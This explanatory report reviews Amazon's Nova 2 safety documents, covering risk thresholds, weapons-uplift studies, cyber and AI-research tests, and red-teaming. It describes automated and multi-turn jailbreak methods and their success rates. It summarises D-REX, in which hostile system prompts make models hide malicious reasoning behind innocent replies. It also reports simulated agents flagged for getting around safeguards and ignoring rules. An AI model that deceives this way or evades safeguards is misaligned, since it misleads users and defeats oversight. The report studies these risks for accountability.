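# Responsible AI and safety documentation for Amazon's Nova 2 models

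## The Nova 2 models, their safety documents and Amazon's risk thresholds

Nova 2 is a family of four AI models that Amazon announced on 2 December 2025. Customers use the models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. Most customers are companies that build the models into chatbots, phone lines, document processing and software agents. Amazon tested whether three of the four models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research, and judged those three safe to release. Nearly all the evidence for that judgement comes from a handful of Amazon's own documents, which differ considerably in which models they cover and how much they disclose.

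### The four models and where they stand

Amazon describes the models in *Amazon Nova 2: Multimodal Reasoning and Generation Models* (the Nova 2 report), the technical report and model card from the launch. Nova 2 Lite, the fast, low-cost model, accepts text, images and video and produces text. Nova 2 Pro, the most capable, also accepts audio. Nova 2 Omni accepts the same inputs as Pro and produces images as well as text. Nova 2 Sonic takes in speech and responds with speech in real time. Lite, Pro and Omni can reason step by step before answering, and customers can turn this reasoning off or set it to low, medium or high. Safety testers therefore have more than one mode of each model to check. In the same announcement, Amazon introduced Nova Forge, a service that lets companies build variants of Nova using their own data.

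Sonic was generally available, meaning open to any AWS customer, from the day of the launch. Pro started in preview, a form of limited early access, and The Decoder listed it as a preview in December 2025 in *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*. The best source for Lite and Omni is a paper by Amazon safety researchers, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), which describes Lite as the generally available model of the series. The paper leaves out Sonic, but its wording suggests that Omni was still in preview eight weeks after the launch.

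In July 2026 Business Insider reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Amazon had begun to wind down most of its flagship Nova models, including Omni. Reuters relayed the report in *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*, with a comment from an Amazon spokesperson who neither confirmed nor disputed the list of affected models. According to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*, existing customers keep access to the models on that list, but Amazon no longer develops them. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *Efter miljardsatsningen*, named Lite, Sonic and Nova Forge among the products Amazon is still developing. Nova 2 Pro is on neither list.

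Sonic has changed the most. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2* (2026) record refreshes in March and May 2026. AWS applied the May refresh to the running model without any action by customers. The changes concern speech quality. In May, for example, AWS claimed 88% fewer errors in which the model speaks a wrong code, amount or address, measured on its own data. The 30 August 2026 version of the notes contains no entry for a Nova 2.5 Sonic, so that model's status is unclear.

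The Nova 2 safety documents do not cover Amazon's newest model, Ergo. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon announced Ergo on 1 December 2026 and that anyone may download, modify and run its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on their own machines. Ergo handles only text and comes from Frontier Model Research, a different group from the one behind Nova, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*.

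### The documents and the models they cover

Five dated documents bear on the safety of Nova 2, two of them written after the models existed:

- The first Nova report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* by Amazon (2025), documents the generation that the company launched in December 2024: Pro, Lite, Micro, the image generator Canvas and the video generator Reel. It matters here because Amazon refers back to it for methods.
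- Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, of February 2025, is a company policy for all its frontier models, meaning its most advanced ones. It sets out which abilities count as dangerous and what the company will do about them.
- Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 31 October, answers a questionnaire for AI developers on the website of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. It covers the Nova models of that time and predates Nova 2 by a month.
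- The Nova 2 report, of 2 December 2025, covers all four models. Amazon's Artificial General Intelligence group wrote it, mainly to present performance results, and gave responsible AI a short chapter near the end.
- The Nova 2 Lite evaluation, of 27 January 2026, is the paper by Krishna and colleagues, eight members of Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team. They tested Lite against the framework, as the company had done for Nova Premier, its earlier flagship, in 2025.

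AWS also publishes a service card for Nova 2 Lite, which tells customers about the model's intended uses and limits.

The clearest gap in the framework evaluations is the omission of Sonic, for which Amazon gives no reason. The Nova 2 report limits these evaluations to Lite, Omni and Pro, "with detailed testing" for Lite and Pro only. The only omission it identifies in Omni's lighter testing is the extra work with outside assessors, which covered just Lite and Pro. Yet Amazon states its findings for the whole family, reporting that "Nova 2" remains below the threshold in each domain. As a voice model built for customer calls, Sonic may offer an attacker nothing that Pro does not, but it can also call software tools. Amazon's framework sets no cut-off, by size or capability, that would show why one Nova 2 model counts as a frontier model and another does not.

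In the full evaluation paper, Krishna and colleagues cover only Lite and promise safety reports on other Nova models "as they are made generally available". They call their results "indicative" for Nova Act, Amazon's service for agents that operate web browsers, because a custom version of Lite powers it. No comparable paper on Pro, Omni or Sonic appears to have followed by December 2026. Amazon may not have broken its promise for Pro and Omni, because the promise doesn't cover models that stay in preview, even though preview customers are using them. Sonic, however, had already been generally available for eight weeks when Amazon published the promise. Amazon's most detailed safety evidence therefore concerns Lite, the smaller of its two main reasoning models. For Pro, the public record on dangerous abilities consists of a few paragraphs from launch day. In one of them, Amazon calls its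 finding on weapons current and says that assessments continue.

### How the Frontier Model Safety Framework works

Amazon published the framework at the AI Action Summit in Paris, in line with commitments that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Its central promise is that Amazon will not deploy a model with dangerous abilities until suitable safeguards are in place.

Two of the three thresholds turn on uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can do. An uplift study measures this with a controlled trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without. The critical capability thresholds are these:

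- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The model can give "expert-level, interactive instruction" that amounts to material uplift over public research and tools, and with which "a non-subject matter expert" could "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon".
- Offensive cyber operations. The model gives material uplift, against the same baseline, to "a moderately skilled actor". Amazon's example is a person with an undergraduate's understanding of the field. With the model this person could "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities" and also "automate the development and exploitation" of them.
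- Automated AI research and development. The model can take over the work completely, "replacing human researchers and fully automating the research, development, and deployment" of new frontier models. Those models must also pose a severe risk, for instance by speeding up work on enhanced CBRN weapons or methods of cyberattack.

These thresholds are high, in large part because they join requirements with "and". On a literal reading, a model that could teach a novice to make a weapon but not to deploy it would stay below the first threshold. A model that found new vulnerabilities without automating their exploitation would stay below the second, and one that did nine-tenths of a research team's work would stay below the third. A finding of "below the threshold" therefore means that a model can't do everything the threshold describes, but it may still give real help with parts of it. The baseline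 for measuring uplift is also unclear. Amazon names internet search as an example of an existing tool and does not mention rival chatbots. If those count, even a very capable model would add no uplift if it only matched its competitors.

Amazon commits to two tests before deployment. A "maximal capability evaluation" is meant to find the limit of what the model can do in each domain, and a safeguards evaluation checks whether the model's protections are adequate. The evidence comes from automated benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks that a program marks), uplift studies and expert red teaming, in which specialists try to make the model behave harmfully. Amazon also promises to re-evaluate deployed models before any major update that could meaningfully raise their abilities. Based on AWS's descriptions, the two refreshes of Sonic would probably not require re-evaluation.

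When a model reaches a threshold, the evaluation team reports this to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon then adds safety and security measures. Safety measures stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability. They include guardrails, which consist of refusals the model learns in training and filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Security measures protect the guardrails and the model's weights against theft and tampering. The team tests the model again with all these measures in place, and senior leaders decide whether to release it. If the safeguards fail, Amazon withholds the model until it has better ones.

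Amazon handles every step of that decision internally, and the framework gives no outside body a veto. The framework restricts only public deployment, so Amazon does not commit to stop training a model that crosses a threshold or to stop using it internally. This matters most for the third threshold, because a company could automate its AI research without releasing anything. The filters protect only models that run on Amazon's servers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model such as Ergo can run it without them.

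Krishna and colleagues depart from the framework's wording at the start of their cyber section, where they define the threshold as enabling "a non-expert" to find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities. Three pages later, in their conclusion on the human testing, they refer to "moderately skilled actors", as the framework does. A model needs to supply far more to turn a novice into a capable attacker than to help someone who already has an undergraduate's knowledge, so a test built around novices would clear some models that meet the framework's threshold. The term "non-expert" fits Amazon's CBRN threshold, and they may have carried it over by mistake.

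Their paraphrases also omit the requirement that the model automate the work, which has the opposite effect of making the threshold easier to cross. The final verdict probably still holds, because it rests on the right kind of attacker, and a model that does not materially help such a person find and exploit new vulnerabilities does not materially help them automate the process either. But the slip leaves it unclear which attacker the testers had in mind when they designed their exercises.

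Amazon committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and updating it as necessary, so the first review was due by February 2026. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed Amazon among twelve companies with a policy of this kind. A month later, Krishna and colleagues still used the 2025 text, and no newer version appears to be public. Amazon could have met its commitment without publishing anything if the review led to no changes.

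### What changed from the first Nova report

The responsible-AI chapter takes up parts of five pages in the first Nova report and parts of three in its successor. Both chapters start from the same eight dimensions: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. Both also divide red teaming among an internal Amazon team, outside specialists and an automated system.

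| Subject | First Nova report | Nova 2 report |
|---|---|---|
| The eight dimensions | A definition of each | A mention, with a citation |
| Training for safe behaviour | Curated data, sample conversations in several languages, human preference ratings, a dedicated reward model | A reference to the earlier approach |
| Filters | Separate moderation models for prompts and for responses | "Robust guardrails" carried over from Nova 1 |
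| Benchmarks | Three named public sets, plus private ones | Public and private sets, plus two built with partners; reasoning switched on and off |
| Internal red teaming | More than 300 attack techniques, grouped by type | No count |
| Outside red teaming | A summary of each partner's method | Names of firms and broad areas of work |
| Automated red teaming | A step-by-step account | An upgraded version, with agentic tests |
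| Critical capability thresholds | None; the framework did not yet exist | Evaluations in three domains |
| Marking of AI-made images | Invisible watermark, metadata, detection tool | No mention in the main text |

The framework evaluations are the main addition, although Amazon had already hired specialists to probe the first-generation models' knowledge of CBRN weapons. The tests with reasoning on and off are new because the models could not previously switch between the two. The multilingual, multimodal and agentic red teaming, which Amazon also presents as an upgrade, is only partly new. Amazon had already run automated attacks across several languages and several kinds of input and output in the first report. It has added tests of agents, meaning models that use tools and take actions, and adapted the red teaming to what Sonic and Omni can do.

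The Nova 2 report cites the automated red-teaming system, FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming), but does not explain how it works. Amazon did explain it for the first generation of Nova models. FLIRT starts from seed prompts that human evaluators have flagged as likely to provoke a bad answer. A second language model writes new prompts modelled on the seeds, the system puts them to Nova, and the ones that draw a prohibited response become examples for the next round. Amazon said it also used the system on the first generation to catch needless refusals.

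Amazon can reasonably cite the first report's methods for Nova 2, but that report's figures cover only the first generation. For those models, the red-teaming firm ActiveFence wrote over 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories, and the consultancy Deloitte put a panel of 30 questions on biological weapons to the models. ActiveFence also worked on Nova 2, but Amazon does not disclose how many prompts it wrote or whether the number of attack techniques has changed from 300. Neither chapter contains a figure for how often the models failed.

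Amazon's coverage of generated images has shrunk the most. For Canvas and Reel, Amazon described an invisible watermark that it had made robust to rotation, resizing, flipping and colour inversion. In videos, every frame carried the watermark, which survived a common form of compression. Canvas images also carried metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. Amazon promised a public tool that would detect the watermark and return a confidence score rather than a yes or no. In its October 2025 answers to the G7 process, Amazon said that Canvas, Reel and the first Sonic all watermark their output.

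Omni, released a month later, was the stronger image generator. Human raters from an outside vendor preferred its images to Canvas's in 85.8% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. About 41% of the test prompts were in the people category, and Omni can edit existing images as well as make new ones, so convincing fakes are a real risk. However, the main text of the Nova 2 report describes no watermark, provenance metadata or detection tool for Omni. Amazon may well mark the images and document this in material for customers. The only safeguard on image generation mentioned in the main text is a content filter, which comes up because Amazon excluded prompts that triggered filters from the quality comparison.

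## What the automated tests measured and found

### Everyday harms

Amazon used its own private benchmarks to test the Nova 2 models on everyday harms such as insults, sexual content and talk of self-harm, and policy experts reviewed the assessments. A company that builds a chatbot on Nova 2 is far more likely to have trouble with these harms than with a request for help with a nerve agent. In the Nova 2 report, Amazon described the outcome as "consistent rejection of unsafe prompts" but gave no score. It also ran public benchmarks, including BOLD, a dataset for measuring bias in generated text, and gave no scores for those either.

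AWS's service card, *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), contains three scores, all for Lite. The model responded safely to over 98% of 6,400 prompts that sought harmful content on subjects such as self-harm and animal abuse, leaving up to about 128 unsafe responses. It also responded safely to over 95% of 8,500 toxic prompts, which covered violence, insults, hate symbols and sexual content, leaving up to about 425 unsafe responses. For 1,400 prompts that tried to draw out stereotypes and other bias, the rate was 95.8%, or about 59 failures.

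These sets are large enough that chance hardly affects the scores. Even on the smallest, the margin of error is only about one percentage point. The difficulty of the prompts matters much more, and nobody outside Amazon can judge it. A 98% refusal rate would be far more impressive against skilled attacks than against blunt requests. AWS doesn't say how serious the failures were, and it gives no results for Nova 1 or rival models on the same prompts, so customers can't tell whether Lite is an improvement. Keeping the prompts private does make them less likely to leak into the web text that models train on. But AWS chose these scores as examples from a larger collection of tests.

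The card also omits how often the model refuses harmless requests. This matters because a model that refused everything would score 100% on all three sets but be useless. AWS also tested Lite on harmless prompts, and its listed benchmarks include a non-toxic set from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. AWS therefore probably knows roughly how often Lite refuses harmless requests.

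It is also unclear how much of the safe behaviour comes from the model itself. AWS attributes the toxicity score to Lite's "end-to-end guardrails", which presumably means the trained refusals and the filters together. It credits the other two scores to the model, but elsewhere in the card describes filtering as something the model does, so the filters may have contributed to all three scores.

The best source for comparing Nova 2 with its rivals is a test by the networking company Cisco. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers, using 2,006 single prompts per model as well as multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker rephrases and escalates over several messages. Multi-turn attacks succeeded against Nova 2 Lite 7.89% of the time, the lowest rate among the 15 models. The rate was 11.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 24.68% for OpenAI's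 GPT-5.4 and 88.30% for the weakest model.

Lite did worse on single prompts than on multi-turn attacks, as did the two first-generation Nova models in the test. This is odd, because an attacker who can try again should do at least as well as one who gets a single try. However, the two tests use different attacks, so their rates are only roughly comparable. Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%) both did better than Lite on single prompts.

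Conley and Chang say they measured base models, not finished products with content filters. But AWS says Lite's service filters the prompts and responses that pass through its API, the interface customers' software uses to call the model. If Cisco used the ordinary API, some of Lite's resistance may come from those filters.

### D-REX and QRLLM

The Nova 2 report names two benchmarks that Amazon built with partners, D-REX and QRLLM. Amazon reports "strong performance of Nova suite of models" but gives no Nova 2 result on either benchmark. The Nova results that stand out in the benchmarks' research papers are for older models.

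D-REX tests for deceptive reasoning, in which a model follows a malicious instruction in its private reasoning while its response looks innocent. Krishna, Jones and colleagues (2025) built it from a competition in which contestants wrote hostile system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In one scenario, a supposedly neutral history tutor had to nudge users towards conspiracy theories whenever they asked about events such as the moon landing. The competition had seven scenarios and seven anonymised models and produced 8,162 samples. An attack counts as a success only if the reasoning reflects the malicious instructions and the response hides them.

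The Nova model in that group was the first-generation Nova Pro. Attacks written specifically for it succeeded 28.22% of the time, the lowest rate of the seven models. The others ranged from about 37% to 42%. Of 500 prompts drawn at random from the whole competition, only one (0.20%) succeeded against Nova Pro. The two results are hard to reconcile, because if about a seventh of those prompts had targeted Nova Pro and 28% of them had worked, around 20 would have succeeded. The sample may have left such prompts out, but until someone explains the gap, the 28% figure is safer to rely on.

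Three of the nine researchers work for Amazon, and Nova Premier was one of the four models that scored the attacks. The researchers used the lowest of the four scores for every model tested, so including Nova Premier as a judge does not obviously favour Nova Pro. A Nova 2 result would be more useful, because Nova 2 Lite, Pro and Omni have a built-in reasoning mode. But AWS hides Lite's reasoning from customers, so outsiders could not run the full test on that mode without Amazon's help.

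QRLLM, since renamed C3LLM, estimates how likely a conversation is to end in a catastrophic response, such as instructions for a biological weapon. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team from the University of Illinois and Amazon, describes the method. The method starts with a pool of questions about chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and other illegal acts, links questions with similar meanings, and draws random sequences from the resulting network. In the adaptive version, the next question tends to be closer to the harmful goal if the model answered the last one, and further from it if the model refused. A second model judges whether any response reveals the dangerous information.

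The team use many such conversations to calculate a range that should contain, with 95% confidence, the true probability of a catastrophic response. A range of 0.4 to 0.6, for example, would mean that roughly half of the conversations drawn this way produce a catastrophic response. This is more informative than a pass rate on a fixed list of attacks, but it applies only to the kinds of conversation the method generates and depends on the judge's verdicts being correct.

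Wang and colleagues found that Nova Premier and Claude Sonnet 4 were the safest models they tested. For the worst model, the lower end of the range reached 70%. An online article about the study, also titled *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, attributes Nova Premier's result largely to built-in guardrails that often block unsafe content. Amazon carried those guardrails over to Nova 2, so a similar result is plausible, but the guardrails must also cover Nova 2's new abilities.

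### Recognising harmful content

The only table of scores in the responsible-AI chapter of the Nova 2 report is for content moderation, the task of deciding whether a piece of text is harmful. Amazon says this task is "not directly related to model safety". The company used three public datasets: Aegis and WildGuard, which developers use to build and test guardrails for language models, and Jigsaw, a set of toxic online comments.

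The scores are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R). Precision (P) is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall (R) is the share of harmful items that the model flags. A model that flagged everything would have perfect recall, but its poor precision would lower its F1 score.

| Dataset | Nova 2 Lite | Nova 2 Pro | Nova 2 Omni | Nova 1 Lite | Nova 1 Pro | Best non-Amazon model in the comparison |
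|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 85.84 | 81.39 | 80.74 | 77.10 | 84.37 | 83.89 (GPT-5 Mini) |
| WildGuard | 84.73 | 84.88 | 84.08 | 76.02 | 75.25 | 84.71 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Jigsaw | 56.53 | 54.67 | 57.79 | 50.44 | 45.75 | 58.86 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |

Nova 2 Lite leads on Aegis by about two points. Nova 2 Pro leads on WildGuard, but its margin over Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is negligible. Most results in the table support Amazon's claim of "significant jumps" over Nova 1, but Nova 2 Pro scored three points below Nova 1 Pro on Aegis, a decline Amazon doesn't discuss. All of these results are for models with reasoning turned off.

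Amazon also takes the scores as a sign of "corresponding alignment", meaning that the models both recognise bad content and behave well. That inference is weak because, although a model must recognise a harmful request to refuse it, it can recognise the request and still comply.

### Weapons knowledge

Amazon has published scores in the three domains of the Frontier Model Safety Framework for Lite only. Krishna and colleagues compared Lite with two older models on five main benchmarks for CBRN weapons. Lite's figures are its best results across the low, medium and high reasoning settings, which is the right choice for testing how dangerous a model could be.

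| Benchmark | What it tests | Nova 2 Lite | Nova Premier | Nova 1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Chem | 408 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| ProtocolQA | 108 lab procedures with an error to correct | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 open-ended questions on mistakes in 11 lab procedures, marked by another model | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
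| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting of complex virology work | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Lite is clearly stronger than Nova 1 Pro on practical laboratory questions but about level with Nova Premier, which Amazon had already released. Lite leads Premier by about one question on ProtocolQA. Its only visible gain over Premier is in chemistry, where it leads by about 20 questions.

The two WMDP tests are the weakest measures of danger. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 0.25. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) explains that WMDP's makers removed sensitive information before publishing the benchmark. A high score therefore shows familiarity with the surrounding science, not detailed knowledge of how to cause harm.

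According to Krishna and colleagues, expert virologists average only 22.1% on the virology test, even with internet access. Lite scored 29%, and Nova Premier also beat the expert average. But the Nova 2 report doesn't name this test among the benchmarks Amazon used, and the 2025 Premier paper covered only the other four.

Scoring above the experts' average does not put Lite over the threshold, which is that a non-expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon with the model's help. Lite still got about seven in ten questions wrong, and a novice would struggle to tell which of its answers were right. Written questions also don't test whether someone can do the hands-on work, obtain materials or deliver a weapon.

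Still, this result means Amazon can no longer argue that the model knows less than experts about virology troubleshooting, and "expert-level" instruction is part of the threshold. The case for safety then has to rest on the other parts of the threshold, above all on whether a novice could act on the advice, which only tests with people can settle. Krishna and colleagues set no benchmark score at which they would consider the threshold crossed, so the scores can't show whether the model has crossed it.

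The automated tests also covered Lite's understanding of chemical structures in images. Specialists chose 105 chemicals, some dangerous, some safe and some contested, and wrote questions that the model should either answer or refuse. Lite's accuracy fell between that of Nova 1 Pro and Nova Premier, and it handled dangerous queries more safely than Premier. None of the automated tests focuses on radiological or nuclear weapons. This gap is important because the only meaningful uplift in the human testing was in the radiological domain.

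### Cyberattacks

Krishna and colleagues tested cybersecurity knowledge separately from the ability to carry out an attack. On two of the knowledge benchmarks, CyberMetric and part of the SECURE suite, Lite answered over 85% of questions correctly, about the same as the earlier models or slightly better.

Cybench, the practical test, has 40 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a program or decode data to recover a hidden piece of text. In guided mode the model gets the problem in smaller steps, and in unguided mode it has to work out the steps itself.

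Without guidance, Nova 1 Pro and Nova Premier each solved one challenge (2.5%), and Lite solved four (10%). With guidance, the two older models each solved three (7.5%), and Lite solved six (15%). Krishna and colleagues call Lite's gain a 7.5% improvement, but it is 7.5 percentage points, or three challenges, in both modes. In relative terms, Lite solved four times as many challenges as its predecessors without guidance and twice as many with it.

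The unguided result matters more for the framework because the cyber threshold includes automation. But with so few successes, a couple of lucky runs could account for much of the difference, and Krishna and colleagues don't report how often they ran each challenge. Even with guidance, Lite failed 34 of the 40 challenges. Most of the gains came on challenges rated "easy" or "very easy", and more reasoning made little difference.

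They also describe what Lite did in individual challenges:

- In cryptography, it solved the two challenges they describe by spotting the flaw in the encryption and writing code to decode the message.
- In network forensics, it recovered stolen data from recorded traffic, but only with a person guiding the analysis.
- In attacks on network services, it solved one challenge with guidance. On two harder ones it completed one of three steps and two of four.
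- On websites, it completed all four steps of one challenge. In another it found exposed files but did not get past the access controls.
- In work on compiled programs, it recognised a memory flaw without producing a working attack, and it completed two of four steps in a reverse-engineering challenge.

Lite seems able to identify many weaknesses but rarely turns them into a working attack. Krishna and colleagues suggest that its abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education and defensive analysis", which is a generous reading of what were mostly failures. Lite did complete a real attack in the network-service challenge, where it got around a list of forbidden commands. When it failed to build an attack on a compiled program, nothing in their description suggests that caution was the reason.

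It matters whether a model can't carry out an attack or merely won't, because attackers can often talk a model out of a refusal. Content filters make the two harder to tell apart. Krishna and colleagues report that in earlier tests of Nova Premier, filters stopped the model before it had finished an attack in one Cybench challenge. Its score there partly measured the safeguards, although tests under the framework are supposed to measure maximal capability. The Lite paper doesn't specify whether the filters were off for Cybench. If they were on, 10% and 15% are minimum estimates of what the model can do.

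Lite's scores are also a poor guide to Pro's abilities. Amazon reports that Pro scored 41.3% and Lite 32.5% on Terminal-Bench, a general test of command-line work. Hacking relies on many of the same skills, so Pro would probably solve more of the Cybench challenges than Lite, but Amazon has published no Cybench score for Pro.

### AI research

To test whether Lite could automate AI research, Krishna and colleagues used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended engineering tasks in machine learning. The model works alone with a limited computing budget, edits code, runs it and checks the result. RE-Bench produces numerical scores, but they published none for Lite. They describe three tasks, which they chose because these gave clear signals:

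- Repairing a damaged model. Someone had corrupted the layer that turns words into numbers, and Lite had to restore it with the help of a smaller, intact model. It worked out that the two models used different names for that layer, then copied the numbers straight across. The copy failed because the layers had different dimensions, a problem that Lite neither anticipated nor fixed.
- Speeding up a training program without changing the resulting model. Lite's first attempts changed the model too much. It eventually found a valid solution by trial and error, but Krishna and colleagues don't say how much time it saved.
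- Building a language model from a very restricted set of operations. Lite wrote and compared several designs but overlooked the training step that a valid submission required.

On this evidence, Lite is far from the third threshold, which requires a model to replace human researchers completely. This inference is stronger than the one in the weapons domain, because a system that can't reliably finish bounded engineering tasks can't run a whole research programme. However, it assumes the testers gave Lite suitable tools and enough attempts.

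Nova Premier attempted versions of the same three tasks in 2025, and Lite did not consistently do better. Premier investigated the damaged model more thoroughly, although its submission also failed. On the restricted language model task, Premier's submission worked, but its loss, or prediction error, was about 7.84, no better than the starting model's. The two papers describe that task somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough. Without scores for the full set of tasks, a reader can't tell whether Lite is better or worse than Premier at AI research.

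Amazon published more about how Premier behaves in groups of agents. Krishna and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed on a research project, with access to realistic software tools. They used other models to check the records for unsafe tool use, attempts to get around safeguards and disregard for the rules. These checks flagged 32.2% of Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Nova 1 Pro's. At least one agent was flagged in 56% of Premier's simulations and 33% of Nova 1 Pro's. After a review, the team judged that none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold. They suggested that Premier was flagged more often because it was capable of more complex interactions.

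This matters for Nova 2 because Amazon built the new models for multi-step work with tools. Amazon says it ran internal simulations of AI research on Lite, Omni and Pro, and Krishna and colleagues mention multi-agent stress tests in their introduction. Neither publication gives the results, so readers can't tell whether the share of flagged behaviour rose again.

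## Human testing and reviews by outside organisations

Amazon tested Nova 2 Lite with people as well as benchmarks in the framework's three domains, but it names outside reviewers for only two. Nemesys Insights, a firm that assesses CBRN risks for Amazon, ran a large study of attack planning, and METR reviewed the evidence on automated AI research. Amazon's own staff ran the cyber tests.

### The Nemesys study of weapons planning

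Krishna and colleagues describe the study in one paragraph. Nearly 800 people took part, and Nemesys concluded that Lite remains below "the overall CBRN threshold". It also found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, which covers weapons that spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In that domain, Lite improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans. Amazon responded by expanding its safety filters and increasing its monitoring of relevant topics.

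Krishna and colleagues don't say whether a comparison group worked without the model, how large the uplift was, or how the plans were scored, which makes the result hard to judge. They also don't report a retest with the new safeguards in place.

Their verdict is also incomplete because they never say that Lite fell below the threshold in the radiological domain, only that it did so in the chemical, biological and nuclear domains and "overall". Amazon's framework has no such overall threshold. It refers to "a CBRN weapon", so a model that gave a novice enough help with a radiological weapon would cross the threshold even if it gave no help with the other three.

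Krishna and colleagues say the results in those three domains confirm "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which implies that the safeguards were on during the study. If so, the study measured how much help people could get from the protected model. It would provide little evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around the filters, although the framework calls for a test of maximal capability.

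Even so, the study was a big advance on Nemesys's earlier test of Nova Premier, because it covered all four kinds of weapon and tested what people could do with the model's answers. In their 2025 evaluation of Premier, Krishna and colleagues report that Nemesys gave it 120 biology prompts and had three experts score each response. Premier answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological part of the threshold. The Lite paper doesn't include a repeat of this prompt test, so readers can't tell whether Lite refuses more of the questions that Premier should have refused.

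### A fuller account, probably of the same study

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes what may well be the same study in far more detail. Four of the eleven researchers are from Nemesys, so the paper is the closest thing to the firm's own account. Five of the others worked on the Lite evaluation. In both papers, the radiological domain is the only one with a confirmed uplift, which is mainly technical.

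However, Gupta and colleagues call the model "a pre-release frontier model" and count 527 participants instead of nearly 800. The larger number may include people who dropped out or took part in a retest. The model could also be Nova 2 Pro, which Nemesys assessed too. The details below therefore apply to Lite only if the two papers describe the same study.

The participants had limited scientific training. In the chemical domain, for example, they had passed at least one college-level course but had not finished a degree. Each was assigned a target, a weapon and a profile of an imaginary attacker, and wrote a plan covering the steps from buying materials to the attack, which nobody carried out. In three of the domains, the attacker worked alone, had $7,500 and wanted to cause at least 100 casualties.

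One group of participants planned with a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model's help on the second. Another group planned with a search engine and then stopped, and a third used the model from the start. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing one. However, no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time.

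A pool of 67 experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant in both comparisons, after correction for the number of measures tested. It also had to be at least 10% of the measure's range, or ten percentage points for a probability. Gupta and colleagues added further tests, including whether at least 10% of the model's instruction was of expert quality and whether the experts' estimates of an attack's chance of success exceeded a level based on real past attempts.

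| Domain | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (below the set level) | 11% (above) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (below) | 2.6% (below) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (above) | 21% (above) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (below) | Not assessed |

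The estimates are for plans made with the model's help, and each is the lowest of several averages.

The researchers designed their tests to put the requirements of AI companies' safety frameworks, including Amazon's, into practice. They count a model as providing uplift in a domain if it exceeds the threshold on every test there, and the pre-release model did so for radiological weapons.

If that model was Lite, there are two plausible ways to reconcile this with Amazon's verdict that Lite "remains below" the threshold. The verdict may describe the model after Amazon fixed the problem. Gupta and colleagues say that Amazon added training data aimed at the dangerous uses and updated its filters, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up testing. They report that outcome in one sentence, without figures. Alternatively, Amazon may take "reliably" in its framework more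 literally. A chance of about one in five would be alarmingly high for an amateur attempting mass murder, but it is not reliable in the ordinary sense.

The negative results are only partly reassuring. Such a strict rule reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss, which is the worse mistake in a safety test. In the chemical domain, the model's help with the practical, non-scientific side of revised plans nearly counted as material. The nuclear scenario was about smuggling nuclear material across a border, so it didn't test whether the model could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

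### Three statements about CBRN risk

Amazon's three descriptions of Lite's CBRN risk give different impressions. In the launch-day report, Amazon said that its evaluations with Nemesys so far put Nova 2 below the threshold, and that deploying it "does not pose an elevated security risk". The paper with the radiological finding followed eight weeks later. In the service card for Lite, AWS says it sees "no indications" that the model "increases access to information" about CBRN threats, compared with internet searches, science articles and paid experts.

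All three can be true if read literally. A model can stay below a high threshold and still provide some uplift. It can also help people turn information they already have into a better plan without giving them access to anything new. The card also uses a generous baseline, since a paid expert could supply almost anything a chatbot could, while the framework compares the model only with public tools and research.

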